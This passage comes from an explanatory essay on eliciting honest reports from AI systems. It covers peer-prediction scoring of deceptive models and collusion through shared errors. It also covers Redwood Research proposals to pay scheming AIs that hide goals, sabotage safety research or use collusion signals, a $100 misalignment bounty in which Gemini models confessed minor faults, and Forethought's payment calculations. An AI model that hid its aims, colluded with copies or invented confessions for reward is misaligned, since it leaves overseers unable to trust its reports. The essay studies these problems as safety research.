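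Other results in the same paper are mixed. An expert with seven billion parameters ranked an honest model above its deceptive twin on 80.6 per cent of questions when the twins were much smaller than the expert. An expert with three billion parameters did so on only 44.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing, when the twins were more than twice its size. In a separate test, peer-prediction scores correlated weakly and positively with correct answers (0.19) when the expert had half a billion parameters, but negatively (−0.16) when it had seven billion. A principal who switched to a larger expert could therefore end up rewarding wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend first testing several experts on questions with known answers.

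That advice is harder to follow where nobody has an answer key. How well scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across topics within mathematics, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Shared errors and collusion

The theorems cover the case where one agent lies and the others are honest. When Qiu and colleagues made two or more of four participants deceptive, an expert with seven billion parameters scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. But with an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, a participant would on the whole have raised its own score by switching to honesty, even when three participants were deceptive.

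Language models may give the same false answer without communicating, because models trained on much of the same text can pick up the same misconceptions. A misconception shared by source and target can earn as much as a shared truth. Like the first letter of a question, shared misconceptions vary from task to task and make one model's answers predictable from another's. Copies of one model are the extreme case, because ten copies may all give the same opinion.

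Using models from different developers reduces the problem. Qiu and colleagues found the same advantage for weak experts when the participants came from different model families, and also when half of the participants were deceptive. This is good evidence that the score does more than reward similarity between models of the same family or agreement with an honest majority. However, all the families could still share errors they learned from the same sources.

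### Paying an AI system to disclose its aims

The hardest report to check is an AI system's statement about its own aims. Peer prediction needs another agent that knows something about the same fact and will report it honestly. The best-informed peers are copies of the system, but if the system has aims it wants to hide, its copies probably have the same reason to hide them.

Some researchers propose buying the information instead. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI system that hides goals its developers didn't intend and has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The system expects to be replaced soon by a more capable model that may not share its goals, so a modest payment could be its best option. In return, it would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research,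 and reveal security holes or the signals that copies use to collude.

A payment for admissions also attracts false ones. Suppose a misaligned system would lose the equivalent of $50 if it were found out, because its developers would retrain it. An offer of $60 for saying "I am misaligned" makes a true admission worthwhile. But a system with good aims has less to lose by saying the same words, and it may want the $60 too, perhaps to donate to charity. If it wants the money and doesn't mind lying, any payment large enough to get the true admission will also get the false one.

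An AI's admission that it is misaligned has some value even without supporting evidence. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that it rules out the possibility that the system is honest, aligned and well informed about its own goals. But the developer still can't tell whether the system is dangerous, confused or lying for money.

Evidence helps to separate these cases if a misaligned system can produce it more easily than an impostor can. Suppose reviewers accept a misaligned system's evidence 80 per cent of the time and an impostor's invented evidence 5 per cent of the time. A $100 payment for accepted evidence is then worth an average of $80 to the misaligned system and $5 to the impostor. With a $10 deduction for each rejected claim, the misaligned system would still average $78, more than the $50 cost of exposure, while the impostor would lose an average of $4.50.

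Redwood Research would pay only systems that really are scheming and able to help. Since reviewers may not be able to judge this today, the developer could keep records, put most of the money in escrow, and settle the claim once it has better tools for reading a model's motives, which may let it check the report. Delayed payment doesn't work for a system that cares only about the near future.

### The $100 tournament

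In May 2025, two researchers tried a small version of this idea. They offered a total of $100 to AI models that reported their own misalignment, asked each model five times, and divided the money according to how important and convincing the evidence was. They said they would most value evidence of scheming or of problems researchers didn't know about, and might pay more than $100 for an unusually compelling report.

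Only two models claimed to be misaligned, both from Google. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so once, reporting that users could prompt it to produce harmful stereotypes. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported problems in all five attempts, including that it made things up and could write propaganda. It also wrote that its wish to win the bounty was a subtle form of scheming. The researchers accepted all six reports as valid but minor, and split the money equally among them.

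The difference between the companies' models may have come from how they used the word "misaligned". Models from OpenAI and Anthropic admitted to some of the same faults but called them limitations, so paying for the label rewarded models that defined it broadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro warned that such bounties could encourage models to write persuasive confessions rather than identify the most serious problems. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out the incentive to invent a confession and declined to make one.

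None of the reports revealed a hidden aim. The models may still have had one, since a small share of $100 might not be enough to get a system to disclose something serious. All of the models are also old by now.

The researchers also asked how the winners wanted to spend the money. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose tests of its own biases, which the researchers ran, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose donations to alignment research. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes using such choices as evidence of a system's values, because a misaligned system would spend the money on what it values. Spending may be better evidence than statements, because money a system spends on hiding its values can't also be spent on what it wants. But when the payment is only a few dollars, a system hoping for larger rewards later could easily give it to a respectable cause.

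### Why the promise must be credible

An AI system has good reason to doubt an offer of payment. Its developers control what it sees and remembers, often test it in invented situations, and could retrain it after a confession without paying, and it can't sue them. The developers have to promise more to make up for this doubt.

Forethought calculates how much to offer a system that values each extra dollar less than the last, with a satisfaction of 1 − e^(−0.01w) from w dollars. The table gives the smallest whole-dollar offer that makes cooperation the better choice if the system thinks a rebellion would have a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. The first row is Forethought's example, and the others follow from the same formula.

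| Chance the system gives to being paid | Offer needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 90% | $82 |
| 50% or less | no offer is enough |

More money can't make up for too little trust here, because even a vast fortune is worth barely more to this system than $1,000. A system that valued every extra dollar equally would be far more expensive. If it had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, the payment would have to be more than half the universe. Forethought therefore suggests training AI systems to be risk-averse, which would keep the necessary payments small enough for developers to build a record of making them. This is still a proposal, and the example assumes that training can produce roughly the right preferences.

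Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold the money and represent the system's interests, so that the system wouldn't have to rely on the company that might retrain it. *Being honest with AIs* adds three policies that companies could announce in advance. A company would never deceive models about deals of this kind. It would choose a string of text, block outside users from entering it, and always tell the truth in any message that contains it. It would also compensate models that harmed their own interests by helping, especially if they had been deceived.

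These promises would restrict research. Developers place models in fictional situations to learn how they behave, and they might want to test a fake offer of payment for a confession. *Being honest with AIs* objects to an experiment on models with hidden harmful behaviour because the researchers offered a deal and did not follow through when the model confessed. It approves more of a later experiment in which researchers kept their main commitments to Claude, although the offer still included false statements about its training. Future models may learn about both experiments from their training data before anyone makes them an offer.
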